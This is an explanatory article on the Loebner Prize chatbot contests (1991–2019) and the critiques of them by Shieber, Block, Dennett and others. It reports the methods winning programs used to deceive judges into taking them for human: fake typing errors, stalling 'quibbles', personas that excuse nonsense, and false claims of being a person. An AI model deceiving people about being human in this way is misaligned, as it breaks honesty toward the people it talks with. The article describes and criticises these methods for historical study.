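# The Loebner Prize and Turing-test contests that rewarded chatbot deception

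## What was the Loebner Prize, and how was it judged?

The Loebner Prize was an annual competition for computer programs that hold typed conversations. From 1991 to 2019, it went each year to the program that the judges found most humanlike. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of brass fittings and theatre equipment, founded the competition and put up the prize money. He took the format from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden parties and tries to tell the machine from the human.

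The competition had a poor reputation among researchers, chiefly because it rewarded deception. "Deception" here means any behaviour that leads a judge to believe falsely that a person is at the other keyboard, whether or not the program has any intentions. Judges scored how human a program seemed, so an entrant could gain from faked typing errors or evasive replies, which were far easier to program than an understanding of the conversation. Stuart Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who had been a referee at the first contest, was the first to make the case against the prize, in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

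### Turing's imitation game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, by the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), begins with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and has to work out which is which. The man tries to cause a wrong answer, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. He then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Later writers have mostly replaced this with a version in which a judge (Turing's interrogator) questions a machine and a human and decides which is the human.

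In Shieber's account, the test rests on the premise that in practice people can recognise intelligence only by behaviour. Humans are intelligent and their conversation is evidence of it, so a machine whose conversation nobody can tell from a human's must count as intelligent too. Failing the test does not prove that a machine lacks intelligence. Turing accepted that a machine might think in some very unhuman way and fail the game, but he set that worry aside because it would not matter if some machine could play well. The argument also depends heavily on the breadth of the conversation, since a machine that is indistinguishable from a human on one narrow subject has shown much less.

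Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. Many people have read this as a pass mark. BBC News' *The hobbyists competing to make AI human*, published during the last Loebner contest, describes a machine as passing if more than 30 per cent of judges take it for human. Turing set no such threshold in the paper, and he was more cautious about a harder version of the game with no questions barred. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that, in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, he put the wait for that version at "at least 100 years".

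Turing's original proposal for the test already included faked errors. He considered the objection that an interrogator could expose the machine with a few sums, because its arithmetic would be too good. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would not try to get the sums right, but would "deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". In a sample exchange earlier in the paper, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the respondent waits about 30 seconds before answering 105621. The correct total is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, so it could be his own or the printer's, but it is the kind of mistake he later recommends. The pause would also help a machine pass as human.

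An entrant who programmed typing errors into a chatbot was therefore doing something Turing had foreseen and allowed. In the 1952 broadcast, he said that the machine would be "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". When asked what the judge could ask the machine, he answered, "Anything." The first Loebner contest also allowed the machine to use tricks, but it took away most of the judge's freedom to choose questions.

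### The rules in 1991

Loebner required only that a contest take place every year and that each one award a prize. He left the rest to a committee, which spent almost two years on the design. Robert Epstein, a psychologist at the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts, organised the event. The committee included the philosophers Daniel Dennett and W. V. O. Quine, as well as Joseph Weizenbaum, whose 1960s program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions.

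The committee saw early on that no existing program had any chance in an open conversation. It therefore narrowed the test in two ways, according to Shieber. Each terminal had a single topic, and both the judges and the confederates, the hidden humans against whom the judges compared the programs, had to stay on it. The judges also had to talk as they would with another person, without "trickery or guile". The Loebner contests kept this format, known as a restricted Turing test, until 1995. Referees sat with the judges and the confederates to settle questions about the rules.

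Douglas Lenat, who was then building a program to hold millions of common-sense facts, told Discover (1992) that restricting the questions made intelligence harder to detect. The Computer Museum in Boston, which hosted the event, had advertised more than 130 requests for application forms, but Epstein would tell the magazine only that the number of programs submitted was "not many more than were accepted". The committee accepted six. In opening remarks quoted in The Computer Museum's *Computers Fool Humans In Restricted Turing Test* (1992), Dennett said that the contest was "still at the paper airplane stage".

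The committee wanted judges and confederates with no special knowledge of computers, and it found them through a newspaper advertisement. The advertisement required English and typing but gave no hint of what the contest was. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992), which draws on the transcripts and on interviews with two of the participants, reports that about forty people answered. At the interview, each prospective judge typed for a few minutes with ELIZA, running on a laptop with no wires attached. When the interviewers asked the applicants whether they had been talking to a human or a computer, over half said a human, which suggested that such judges might also be fooled in the contest.

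The contest had to produce a winner, so the committee needed judges to rank the terminals as well as identify which were human. Each judge listed the terminals' code letters from least to most human-like, and the program with the best average position won the prize. The judge then drew a line through the list to separate the terminals they judged to be computers from those they judged to be human. The organisers told the judges that at least two terminals were human and at least two were programs, so the line could not sensibly go at either end. The line did not affect the prize, so a program could win even if every judge correctly identified it as a computer, as happened in later years.

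### The contest in Boston

The first contest took place at the museum on 8 November 1991, before almost 300 people, 70 of them from the press. Projectors showed the conversations on screens around an auditorium. Ten judges were to question six programs and four confederates, in conversations of about fifteen minutes each. None of the three IBM computers intended for the confederates could connect to the judges' room, and after nearly two hours of repairs the committee went ahead with two confederates. It also cut each conversation to about seven minutes so that reporters could meet their deadlines.

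The programs' topics were burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, whimsical conversation, dissatisfactions in relationships, and second-grade school subjects. The two human confederates talked about Shakespeare and women's clothing. On average, the judges ranked both humans above all six programs. The highest-ranked program, by the software author Joseph Weintraub, won $1,500 and a bronze medal. Its topic was whimsical conversation, in which a nonsensical reply could pass as normal.

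The press reported where the judges drew the line between humans and programs. Ten judges each gave a verdict on six programs, and in eight of the 60 verdicts a judge mistook a program for a human. Five of the eight were for Weintraub's program. Two were for a program about relationships by Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist who had earlier written a program that simulated a paranoid patient, and one was for a program that simulated a seven-year-old.

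Judges also mistook people for computers. Cynthia Clay, the confederate who talked about Shakespeare, was a writer who knew the plays extremely well. To keep herself interested, she gave a different answer each time a judge asked for her favourite play, and she warned people that naming *Macbeth* brings bad luck. Shieber counted three judges who took her for a computer, while Epstein said that two judges had mistaken a confederate for a machine. At least one of the judges who misjudged Clay reasoned that no human could know that much about Shakespeare. More judges took Clay for a machine than took any program except Weintraub's for a person. Rose-Ann San Martino, a judge whom Seibel interviewed, talked to Clay first and could not tell whether she was human, because San Martino did not yet know how well a computer could talk. She recognised the programs she met afterwards because they repeated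 their answers and ignored her questions.

Some of the eight errors may have come from the scoring rules. Shieber pointed out that, with only two confederates left, a judge who put Clay on the machine side had to put at least one program on the human side or break the instruction that at least two terminals were human. Epstein replied that the instruction could have forced the mistake in only two cases, and that two judges had ignored it anyway and drawn their line after a single entry. Shieber answered that two forced mistakes were exactly his point. Even if both were forced, the other six errors came from the judges' impressions, and three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had ranked it above one or both of the real people.

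Half the judges had misidentified the winner after seven minutes, whereas Turing had forecast that about three in ten would do so after five. But the program faced an easier test than the one Turing described. His interrogators each had a human and a machine to choose between, and could ask them anything in any way they liked. The Boston judges gave a separate verdict on each terminal, kept to one subject and could not set traps. According to Shieber, people who knew computers had no trouble telling the programs from the humans. The press coverage, which reached the front page of *The New York Times*, conveyed little of this, and *Discover* warned its readers that the contest had not shown computers to be close to human intelligence.

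### The later contests and the end of the series

The contest continued every year, as Loebner had required. In 1992 the judges again had to keep to a set subject at each terminal, such as cooking or pets, and Education Week (1993) reported that several mistook a program for a person. Weintraub won again in 1992, 1993 and 1995. There were also two larger prizes, which no one ever won. The silver medal came with $25,000 and was for a program that judges could not tell from a human in text. The gold medal came with $100,000, and under the later rules a program also had to handle sound and images to win it. Loebner planned to end the contest once a program won gold. Salon (2003) repeats his own account that he had spent more than $200,000 on the contest by then.

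No program won the silver medal in 2000, the date of Turing's forecast. At Dartmouth College that January, the judges talked for about fifteen minutes with each of six programs and four humans and ranked all ten, according to The Dartmouth's *College hosts computer IQ contest* (2000). The annual prize went to A.L.I.C.E., a chatbot by Richard Wallace that won twice more. In 2008 the organisers at the University of Reading used two formats that go back to Turing, according to *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game*. Judges held one-to-one conversations in the preliminary round and questioned a human and a program side by side in the final. The winner, Elbot, fooled three of the twelve judges in the final.

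By 2011 the judges were no longer amateurs. That year's panel consisted of two academics, one of them a professor of artificial intelligence, and two science and technology journalists. University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011) records that each judge faced a program and a human confederate together and had to identify the computer. All four judges were right every time. The silver medal was not awarded, and Bruce Wilcox's program Rosette took the bronze on its average rank. A second panel, made up of schoolboys, had only ten minutes for each program. They also spotted every machine, but they ranked Rosette last of the four finalists.

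To win outright in the later contests, a program had to fool at least half the judges in 25-minute conversations. BBC News reported in 2019 that none had ever done so. Weintraub's program fooled five of ten judges in 1991, but in a restricted test that could not earn the grand prize. Steve Worswick, a designer from Leeds who had by then won four times with his chatbot Mitsuku, told the BBC that the first few questions usually revealed which party was the bot. Weintraub, Wallace, Wilcox and Worswick won sixteen of the twenty-nine annual prizes between them.

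Loebner's funding ended when he died in December 2016. AISB, a British society for artificial intelligence research that had organised the contest since 2014, held it at Bletchley Park until 2018 and then moved it to Swansea. The 2019 event was not a real Turing test, because members of the public, many of them schoolchildren, talked with seventeen chatbots that they knew to be chatbots, and there were no human confederates for comparison. Swansea University announced in *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019) that Worswick had won for the fifth time. Before the event, the organiser had told entrants in *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019) that the prize would continue as a regular part of an annual exhibition, but no further contest took place.

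## How did programs get judges to take them for human?

Most entrants in the Loebner contests relied on methods that were decades old. After the 1991 event, Epstein remarked that the field had made little progress in the twenty-five years since ELIZA. Shieber thought this conclusion dubious, but he found ELIZA's tricks throughout the transcripts. Later entrants added invented life stories, simulated typing and many ways to avoid a question.

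### Echoes and keywords

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1964 and 1966. The program looks for keywords in the user's text and applies rules from a script to turn the words into a reply. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, makes the program imitate a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to talk by reflecting their statements back to them. When a young woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, the program replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here". When she mentioned her mother, it replied, "Tell me more about your family". A therapist can reply like this without knowing anything about the boyfriend or the mother, so the program didn't need that knowledge either. Weizenbaum was shocked by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program, including his secretary, who asked to be left alone with it.

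Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, which won four of the first five Loebner contests, worked in much the same way. In 1991 a judge told it that the weather wasn't very pleasant and asked for a joke to lift the clouds. The word "weather" or "clouds" triggered a stored line: "Everybody talks about the weather but nobody seems to do much about it." The program then took another of the judge's sentences, "Now I think I'm ready for some fun", changed "I" to "you" and "I'm" to "you're", and added a stock opening, "Why do you need to tell me". This produced a passable question about something the judge had said.

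The method breaks down on anything more complicated than a plain statement. A few minutes later the same judge complained, "You're trying to make this difficult for me aren't you?" The program changed "You're" to "I am" and "me" to "you", and put "What makes you think" in front. Those changes work, but a person would also have dropped the tag question at the end. The program kept it and swapped its pronoun too, which gave "I am trying to make this difficult for you aren't i?"

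The success of the echoes also depended on the judge. Saygin and two colleagues, who surveyed the first fifty years of the Turing test, compared two of PC Therapist's conversations from 1995. One judge, who had mentioned being a strict vegetarian, asked what the program had eaten for dinner the day before. The reply included a joke about a man so narrow-minded that he could see through a keyhole with both eyes. When the judge repeated the question, the program asked what a woman wants anyway. The other judge liked to philosophise and called love an "essential cure to my existential schizophrenia". The program repeated the phrase and added "that's amusing", and the two continued in the same way, seeming to understand each other.

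### Characters that excuse nonsense

Kenneth Colby, the psychiatrist whose program about relationships fooled two of the Boston judges, had dealt with the problem of senseless replies in the 1970s with PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. PARRY was more elaborate than ELIZA because it kept a record of the conversation and of its own simulated state of mind, and its replies became angrier when it was provoked. It could also tell stories. When an interviewer asked for more about the people who got on the patient's nerves, PARRY changed the subject with "Do you know anything about bookies?" and then told a story about a bookie who had failed to pay.

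Colby's team gave psychiatrists transcripts of interviews with PARRY and with real paranoid patients. The psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling the two apart. Real paranoid patients often give unresponsive or irrelevant answers, so the psychiatrists could not treat such answers as signs of a machine. Weizenbaum replied with a parody, announcing a model of infantile autism. He supposed that an autistic patient would not respond at all, so his model never responded, and he pointed out that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

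Shieber calls this strategy PARRY's finesse. The programmer picks a character or style that makes senseless or evasive replies look normal. Shieber thought Weintraub had used it in 1991 by choosing as his topic "whimsical conversation", which is really a style of talking. At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether it came back later, but Shieber pointed out that the rule against "trickery or guile" forbade this. Weintraub's second idea, repeating the same question several times, also broke the rule. Shieber considered the entry an artful dodge and thought it deserved to win. The loophole can't fully explain Weintraub's success, though, because he won again in 1995, when judges could ask about anything.

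The best-known later chatbot to use PARRY's trick is Eugene Goostman, which three programmers began developing in Saint Petersburg in 2001. It plays a thirteen-year-old boy from Odesa, in Ukraine, who has a pet guinea pig. One of the programmers, Vladimir Veselov, said a thirteen-year-old is neither old enough to know everything nor young enough to know nothing. Judges could attribute gaps in the character's knowledge to his age and mistakes in his English to his nationality. Goostman came second in the Loebner contests of 2005 and 2008. Its most famous results came at two events outside the Loebner Prize, where it convinced 29 per cent of judges that it was human in 2012 and 33 per cent in 2014.

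In 2014, 30 judges at the Royal Society in London each spent five minutes questioning Goostman and a hidden human side by side, according to Warwick and Shah (2015) in *Can machines think?*. Ten failed to identify Goostman as the machine. Those ten were not necessarily all convinced that they had met a boy, because judges could also mark a party as "unsure", and Warwick and Shah counted every judge who did not make the right identification.

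One of the ten began by asking what Goostman had eaten for breakfast. Goostman replied, "I'm not going to answer such a provocative question!" and asked what the judge did for a living. She was an actress and writer, and Goostman offered to read her books "if they ain't too tedious". She corrected the grammar and called the remark a bit rude. When she said she was very calm and asked "are you?", Goostman's reply included the words "the fact that you are very calm . . . are mine". This looks like the same kind of failed pronoun swap that PC Therapist produced in 1991, but it could pass for a Ukrainian teenager's poor English.

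Wrong answers to simple factual questions were harder to excuse as part of the character. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked how many legs a camel has, and Goostman answered between two and four, perhaps three.

Bad temper works similarly to youth or a foreign accent. Popular Science's *Did A Chatbot Really Pass The Turing Test?* describes MGONZ, a vulgar and insulting program that kept one man arguing for 90 minutes. In the 2010 Loebner contest, Bruce Wilcox's chatbot Suzette acted irritated, angry and finally bored with a persistent judge, and threatened to hang up. The judge voted it human. According to the first-hand account in Slashdot's *Chatbot Suzette Wins 20th Annual Loebner Prize, Fools One Judge* (2010), the confederate in that round was confusing and vague, which must have helped. Suzette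 only tied for second place on the scores, but it won the prize because no other program persuaded a judge that it was human.

### Typing like a person

For years the judges saw each message appear as the other party typed it, so typing speed, pauses and corrections were also evidence. An ordinary program would have given itself away by producing a whole paragraph at once. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1996), the Australian programmer Jason Hutchens objected that this went against Turing's idea that a judge should have only the words to go on. He still made his program simulate typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors, because he thought it had no chance of winning otherwise.

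Slow typing also used up the judges' time. One early entrant made his program type so slowly that a judge could ask only one or two questions in a session. In three exchanges from 1991 that Shieber prints, the replies from Weintraub's program are timed at 61 to 85 seconds after the judge's message, in conversations that lasted about seven minutes. The replies also contain slips such as "pre]fer" and "therfore", which may be programmed errors or noise on the line. Saygin and colleagues thought that very long replies typed very slowly gave a program away, because judges could tell it was stalling.

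These tricks were much less useful when a contest sent each message whole. The official transcripts from the University of Reading (2008) show that the final that year worked this way. The Royal Society tests also sent whole messages, and Goostman's timing in them was often far from human. Two seconds after the actress complained that it was rude, Goostman replied, "Calm down, please", but she still did not identify it as the machine.

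### Avoiding the question

Thomas Whalen won in 1994 with TIPS, a system he had developed to answer typed questions about a particular subject. It suited the contest, which gave each terminal one topic. When the 1995 contest dropped that restriction, Whalen invented a character with a very narrow life to limit what judges would ask. Joe was a university cleaner who could barely read, so he didn't read books or newspapers, and he worked nights, so he missed the evening's television.

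Joe also had a story in which his boss wanted to fire him over a radio that had gone missing from a laboratory. Whalen had prepared answers about it and hoped that judges would ask. This worked well with one judge, who asked where Joe worked, why they wanted to fire him and whether he was in a union. Joe said the bosses would "just make up some excuse". Another judge asked what NATO stood for, and Joe didn't know. When the judge asked about Mark Twain's real first name, Joe replied "Huh?", and when the judge asked what "huh" meant, Joe replied "Beats me". After that the conversation became repetitive.

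Joe lost to PC Therapist. Whalen wrote an account of the contest, and Hutchens lists its main lessons:

- Judges were trying to spot a computer, so they said things that nobody would normally say to a stranger.
- They preferred to bring up their own topics and were reluctant to follow the program's.
- They had little patience with "I don't know" and put up much more readily with a non sequitur, a reply that does not follow from what was said.
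- They agreed that Joe had the most clearly defined personality of any program, but did not count this as a sign of intelligence.

Whalen had refused to use non sequiturs and believed that this was why he kept finishing behind Weintraub. He was explaining his own defeat, but the transcripts partly support him. His character Joe, a night cleaner, could plausibly not know what NATO stands for, but the program had only a few ways of saying so and repeated them. Weintraub's PC Therapist made less sense but always produced a new reply.

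Later programs still avoided questions, but in more varied ways. In 2001 a judge asked a program whether it knew what a non sequitur was, and the International Herald Tribune (2001) printed the reply: "Yes, but I'm not going to tell you; trade secret." *Making it Real* (Wilcox and Wilcox, 2013) gives the most detailed account of how winning entrants wrote such lines. Bruce Wilcox and his wife Sue call them "quibbles" and say that a chatbot sometimes has to stall and pretend that it has understood. When asked whether it had free will, their chatbot Angela, which came second in 2012, would answer, "I did, but someone stole it yesterday." Quibbles made up 18 per cent of Angela's roughly 16,000 rules. The Wilcoxes tried leaving them out when the user had made a statement rather than asked a question, but their testers disliked this because they wanted some sign that the chatbot had heard them.

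Suzette's biography also provided an excuse for its ignorance. Suzette was supposedly an art student in Hawaii, but its memories were really implants in a clone, and they were breaking down. The Wilcoxes later found this story confusing and wrote fuller, more consistent lives for their characters. They attributed most of Angela's improvement to better answers. Angela had more than 1,500 replies for users who asked "why?" at particular points in a conversation, where Suzette could usually only stall.

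A program could also avoid difficult questions by asking its own. Converse, the 1997 winner, opened by asking whether the judge had seen a CNN story the night before about a lesbian couple at a White House party, then asked whether the judge was still a friend of Bill Clinton. One judge doubted that Clinton had any real friends, and another answered "Never was". Converse told both that they really didn't like the guy. It used almost the same sequence with everyone, but no judge could see the other conversations. This counts somewhat against Whalen's finding that judges would not follow a program's lead, since they did follow it when the subject was in the news and the question was about their own opinions.

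### HeX, a month's work

Hutchens combined nearly all of these methods in HeX, the program that won in 1996. He gave himself from 1 to 29 February to design, write and test it. Weintraub had spent five years on PC Therapist, and Hutchens wanted to show that if a month's work could beat it, something was wrong with the contest.

Hutchens began by reading the transcripts of the earlier contests. He found that the biggest giveaway was programs repeating themselves word for word, and that long replies seemed more human than curt ones. Judges often typed several sentences at once, and most of their questions began with a word such as "what" or "where", which made them easy to parse. He had also read a magazine article by a confederate from the 1994 contest who had ranked first among the humans by being irritable and openly rude, so he decided that HeX should show emotions. To keep the program's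 personality consistent, he modelled it on himself.

HeX dealt with the judge's message one sentence at a time. For each sentence it tried a series of methods in a fixed order and moved to the next only when one had failed:

1. It looked for keywords and searched a database for a stored reply that it had not yet used.
2. It checked for common trick questions, such as sums or nonsense words, and answered with a joke.
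3. It generated a sentence with a Markov chain, and used it only if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords.
4. It cut a phrase out of the judge's sentence and put it into one of several hundred templates.
5. It accused the judge of bad grammar or something similar.
6. If it had run out of accusations, it used whatever the Markov chain produced.

A Markov chain, in the form Hutchens used, picks each word at random from those that followed the previous two words in a sample of text, favoring the more frequent ones. If "sat" often follows "the cat" in the sample, the program will often write "the cat sat". The resulting sentences read smoothly from one word to the next but are usually meaningless. Hutchens had already written such a program, MegaHAL, for fun. He trained it on transcripts of past Loebner contests and entered it separately in 1996, expecting it to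 come last.

The fourth method refined ELIZA's technique of repeating the user's words. If a judge asked "What is a glooble?", HeX could answer that it did not know what a glooble was. This was essentially the "I don't know" that judges had disliked from Joe, but HeX included the judge's own word and changed the wording each time. After replying, HeX sometimes raised a new subject, always one for which its database had answers. It also had jokes ready for when a judge typed nothing.

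In Hutchens's sample conversation, HeX answers most small talk with stored replies. It gives its name as Jason, says it comes from Perth and complains of the cold. When the user reports feeling great, a template produces the reply "it's your business, mate!" Asked what it does, HeX answers, "Well, I know what I do, but I refuse to tell you!" In the contest itself, it was easier to see that HeX was assembling its replies from prepared pieces. When one judge described a life of thinking, research, writing and love, HeX replied, "I wonder whether you think sometimes! I am feeling like the judge here!" and the judge typed back "HUh?"

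### The robot that fooled three judges

*Almost Human* (Robson, 2008) reported that Elbot, the 2008 winner, joked about being a robot, while most chatbots tried to claim that they were human. According to Gizmodo, when one judge asked how it was going, Elbot complained that it had poured milk instead of oil over its breakfast, which had then rusted. Three of the twelve judges in the final still took it for the human.

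Elbot's author, Fred Roberts, in *Knowledge Engineering at Artificial Solutions*, was surprised, because he had thought its replies in the final were too long and too obviously robotic. In his favourite conversation from the day, which he reproduces, the judge asked whether Elbot was AI, and it answered, "I am somewhere between ai and not ai." Later the judge asked whether it was a happy human being, and it said that it "would rather be an unsatisfied robot than a satisfied human". Judges may have read such lines as irony, since a person taking part in a Turing test might joke about being a robot, and few people would expect a program trying to pass as human to do so.

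Roberts also designed Elbot's conversations to steer people toward replies he could predict. He wrote provocative lines, collected users' responses and prepared follow-ups for the common ones. When asked for five plus five, Elbot would insist that the answer was eleven, and if the user objected, it would suggest that the user was missing a finger. Most people then argued about the sum, and Roberts had replies ready. He said that he wanted only to entertain people, not to make them believe Elbot was a real, thinking entity.

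Both Goostman and Elbot fooled judges, but only Goostman claimed to be human, by telling them that it was a thirteen-year-old boy. HeX also made a false claim to be human when it said that it came from Perth, although this was true of Hutchens. A program can play a character without making such a claim. Elbot's character was a robot, though it still gave an evasive answer to the direct question. A program can also use whimsy, long replies and swapped pronouns without claiming to be human. Programmed typing errors aren't a claim either, but their only use is as false evidence that somebody is at a keyboard.

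A program could win without most of these tricks. Mohan Embar, whose chatbot Chip Vivant won the 2012 prize, was proud to have done so "without a fake backstory, fake typing errors and a preponderance of canned responses". Chip Vivant had to rank above the other programs, including Angela with its 25-page biography, but it did not have to convince any judge that it was human.

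## Were the critics right that the contest served no purpose?

Shieber argued that the contest wasted effort and measured nothing useful, because its design rewarded "cheap tricks like parrying and insertion of random typing errors". He set aside the philosophical objections to Turing's test and assumed that passing it would show intelligence. He did not accuse anyone of dishonesty, and he thought that Weintraub deserved to win.

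### A prize that worked

Shieber took his model of a good technology prize from aviation. In 1959, when nobody was working on human-powered aircraft, the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first one to fly a half-mile figure of eight. By 1977, when the Gossamer Condor won the prize, several teams were flying substantial distances on muscle power alone.

Shieber thought the Kremer prize succeeded because it had a clear purpose, to draw people into a neglected field, and because its task lay just beyond the technology of the day. Engineers already understood the aerodynamics, the materials and the physiology. Combining them was still very hard, but it did not require a scientific discovery. Nobody ever won the prize that a Paris newspaper had once offered for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, at a time when a hop of one metre could win an award.

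Shieber thought the Loebner Prize failed both as science and as publicity. According to the application form, the contest was meant to further "the scientific understanding of complex human behavior", and he could not see how it did that. Some people defended it as publicity for artificial intelligence, but the publicity was misleading. Newspapers reported a breakthrough, and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until the prize committee threatened to sue him.

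Loebner's reply appeared in the same 1994 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computer science journal. He said that his main purpose had been to develop the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades without running it. Salon's *Artificial stupidity* (2003) reprints a passage in which he called the 1991 event the first formal trial of the test and said that this alone justified it. He also took the word "lessons" in the title of Shieber's article as proof that the contest was advancing the subject. His claim to be first is doubtful, since Colby's team had run a controlled experiment modelled on the test with PARRY in 1972. But Loebner did have a purpose, and it was reasonable to want a public trial of Turing's idea. It is harder to say whether the 1991 contest was one.

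### One topic is not one task

Shieber argued that restricting each conversation to one topic limited the domain but not the task. Finance is a domain, and withdrawing money from a bank account is a task within it that a computer can do. But a program that has to chat about finance like a person still faces nearly all the difficulties of ordinary conversation. Shieber compared the restriction to designing a calculating machine that multiplies only even numbers, which would be no easier to build.

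It was also hard to say where a topic ended. The referees and the committee tried to work out what a judge could ask about Washington, DC, based on what one might say to a stranger on an aeroplane. A question about the city's zoos was fine, but asking whether Washington was bigger than a breadbox was a trick. They could not agree on whether a judge could ask about marmosets in the Washington zoo. During the contest, someone asked Cynthia Clay, the confederate who talked about Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". She answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare while the referees behind her were still worrying about whether the question was allowed.

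According to Shieber, the ban on "trickery or guile" did more damage because it ruled out both methods Weintraub proposed for exposing his own program. The referees had discussed one of them, typing gibberish, the night before. Shieber called the entry unfalsifiable because a judge could attribute its nonsense to whimsy and take any apt reply as a sign of a person.

The philosopher Ned Block, a referee in the judges' room, remembered it differently. He writes in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* that he and other referees did not enforce the ban, and that most of the judges knew too little about computers to think of a tricky question anyway. If he is right, Weintraub's program benefited less from the rule than Shieber believed, and more from the choice of judges. That is still a serious fault in a test, because the same program would have scored quite differently with another ten judges.

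### Bigger springs

To show what happens when a prize comes too early, Shieber imagined a da Vinci prize, founded in 1492 and awarded every year for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner uses springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, so everyone enters the next contest with bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the committee announces that human flight has made little progress, since people are still making springs.

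The announcement mocked Epstein's remark about the lack of progress since ELIZA. In the story, Leonardo da Vinci is studying anatomy and the flight of birds. This work would eventually matter, but it would not have helped anyone get higher in the next year's contest. Shieber thought artificial intelligence was in the same position, and that researchers stayed away because trying to win would take time from their work in the field. In a postscript he reported that the number of programs had fallen from six to three in 1992 and that Weintraub had won again with the same strategy.

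Loebner answered that a prize guaranteed every year left time for long-term work, because an entrant who was not ready could come back later. The poor quality of the early winners did not worry him, as he expected it to encourage other people to enter. He also defended the springs in the flying-contest analogy. An early craze for springs might have made coaches more comfortable, he argued, even if nobody flew, and he cited Mozart's complaint about his sore backside after riding a mail coach to Vienna in 1781.

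There is some evidence for Loebner's first answer. Mohan Embar stopped taking clients at the end of 2007 to write a chatbot from scratch, and won with it in 2012. Loebner's second answer also proved correct, though not in a way he could have wanted. The weak winners attracted Jason Hutchens, who entered HeX to show how easily he could beat them. Neither answer deals with Shieber's main point, which was about what the judges could see. A researcher could spend ten years on a better theory of language and win nothing until the theory made a program seem more human than its rivals.

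Shieber wanted Loebner to give the money for discoveries instead. Specialists would check the results, and a committee of eminent people from several fields would then choose which discoveries to reward, making an award only when one deserved it. He pointed to the Leibniz award, which offered $100,000 for the first major new theorem proved with essential help from a computer and occasionally gave smaller awards until then. Loebner replied that nothing prevented others from setting up prizes and that he looked forward to "The Shieber Prize".

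Shieber answered in a two-page rejoinder, "On Loebner's Lessons". William Rapaport lists it in *The Turing Test*, his review of the anthology that Shieber edited ten years later, and notes that the anthology collects the main writings on the test but does not discuss Loebner or his competition. Shieber had not changed his mind about prizes. When researchers were planning replacements for the Turing test, he told Science (2015) that a contest too far ahead of the technology would be like "setting an X prize for space flight in da Vinci's era".

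### Who called it deception?

Kenneth Stephens argued in *What Has the Loebner Contest Told Us About Conversant Systems?* that the contest rewarded successful entrants for deception and pretence. The writer Mark Halpern came close to the same charge in *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis. He wrote that if a person only echoed our words or parried our questions, we might conclude that they were not acting in good faith or had severe brain damage.

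Block went further than Shieber and blamed Turing's test as well as the contest. He thought a "completely stupid" program had already passed something close to a Turing test in Boston. If the test required judges who know about computers and are good at thinking about thinking, it would no longer define intelligence by behaviour alone, because somebody would have to decide which judges are intelligent enough.

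Block also describes a machine that would fool even good judges. Suppose the test lasts an hour. A judge can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible opening messages is finite, though enormous. Programmers write one sensible reply to each, in the style of, say, Block's Aunt Bubbles. They then do the same for everything the judge could type next, and so on until the hour is up. The machine only looks up stored replies, yet it does as well as Aunt Bubbles would. Block says it has the intelligence of a jukebox. The machine could never be built, because the list would be too large for the universe, but Block only needs it to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence.

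Shieber and Block therefore disagree about what better rules could achieve. Shieber thinks a full Turing test with no limits would be a good test but that it is centuries too soon to hold one, while Block thinks a program could in principle pass it with nothing but stored tricks. Halpern sided with Block. When Loebner wrote to *The New Atlantis* that the 1991 contest was among the worst examples to judge the prize by, Halpern answered that the contests had, if anything, got worse as they came closer to what Turing described.

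### Dennett, Minsky and Hutchens

Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee for the second, third and fourth contests, tried to fix the competition. He and the computer scientist Danny Bobrow proposed a preliminary round modelled on the compulsory figures that skaters used to perform. Programs would have to work out what pronouns referred to, or follow arguments with unstated premises, and only those that did well would go on to the conversations. Loebner rejected the plan and Dennett resigned.

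Dennett said in Salon's *Artificial stupidity, Part 2* (2003) that a serious laboratory would not enter a contest that "somebody's cheezo hobby system" could win because the rules put no real strain on the programs. John Sundman, who wrote the article, suspected that the experts mostly feared embarrassment, because they had promised thinking machines decades earlier and failed to deliver them. Both explanations could be true, since a laboratory that expected to lose to a joke program had good reason to stay away whether or not its own system was any good.

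Dennett's preliminary round probably wouldn't have kept the tricks out. Shieber had already warned that narrow tests invite shortcuts. He cited the Message Understanding Conferences, a series of government-sponsored evaluations where entrants were moving towards keyword-spotting and templates because these suited the task. Much later, researchers built the Winograd Schema Challenge around ambiguous pronouns, hoping that a system could not succeed using only statistics from large collections of text. Anthony Cohn reports in a paper for the OECD that statistical methods did far better on it than anyone had expected.

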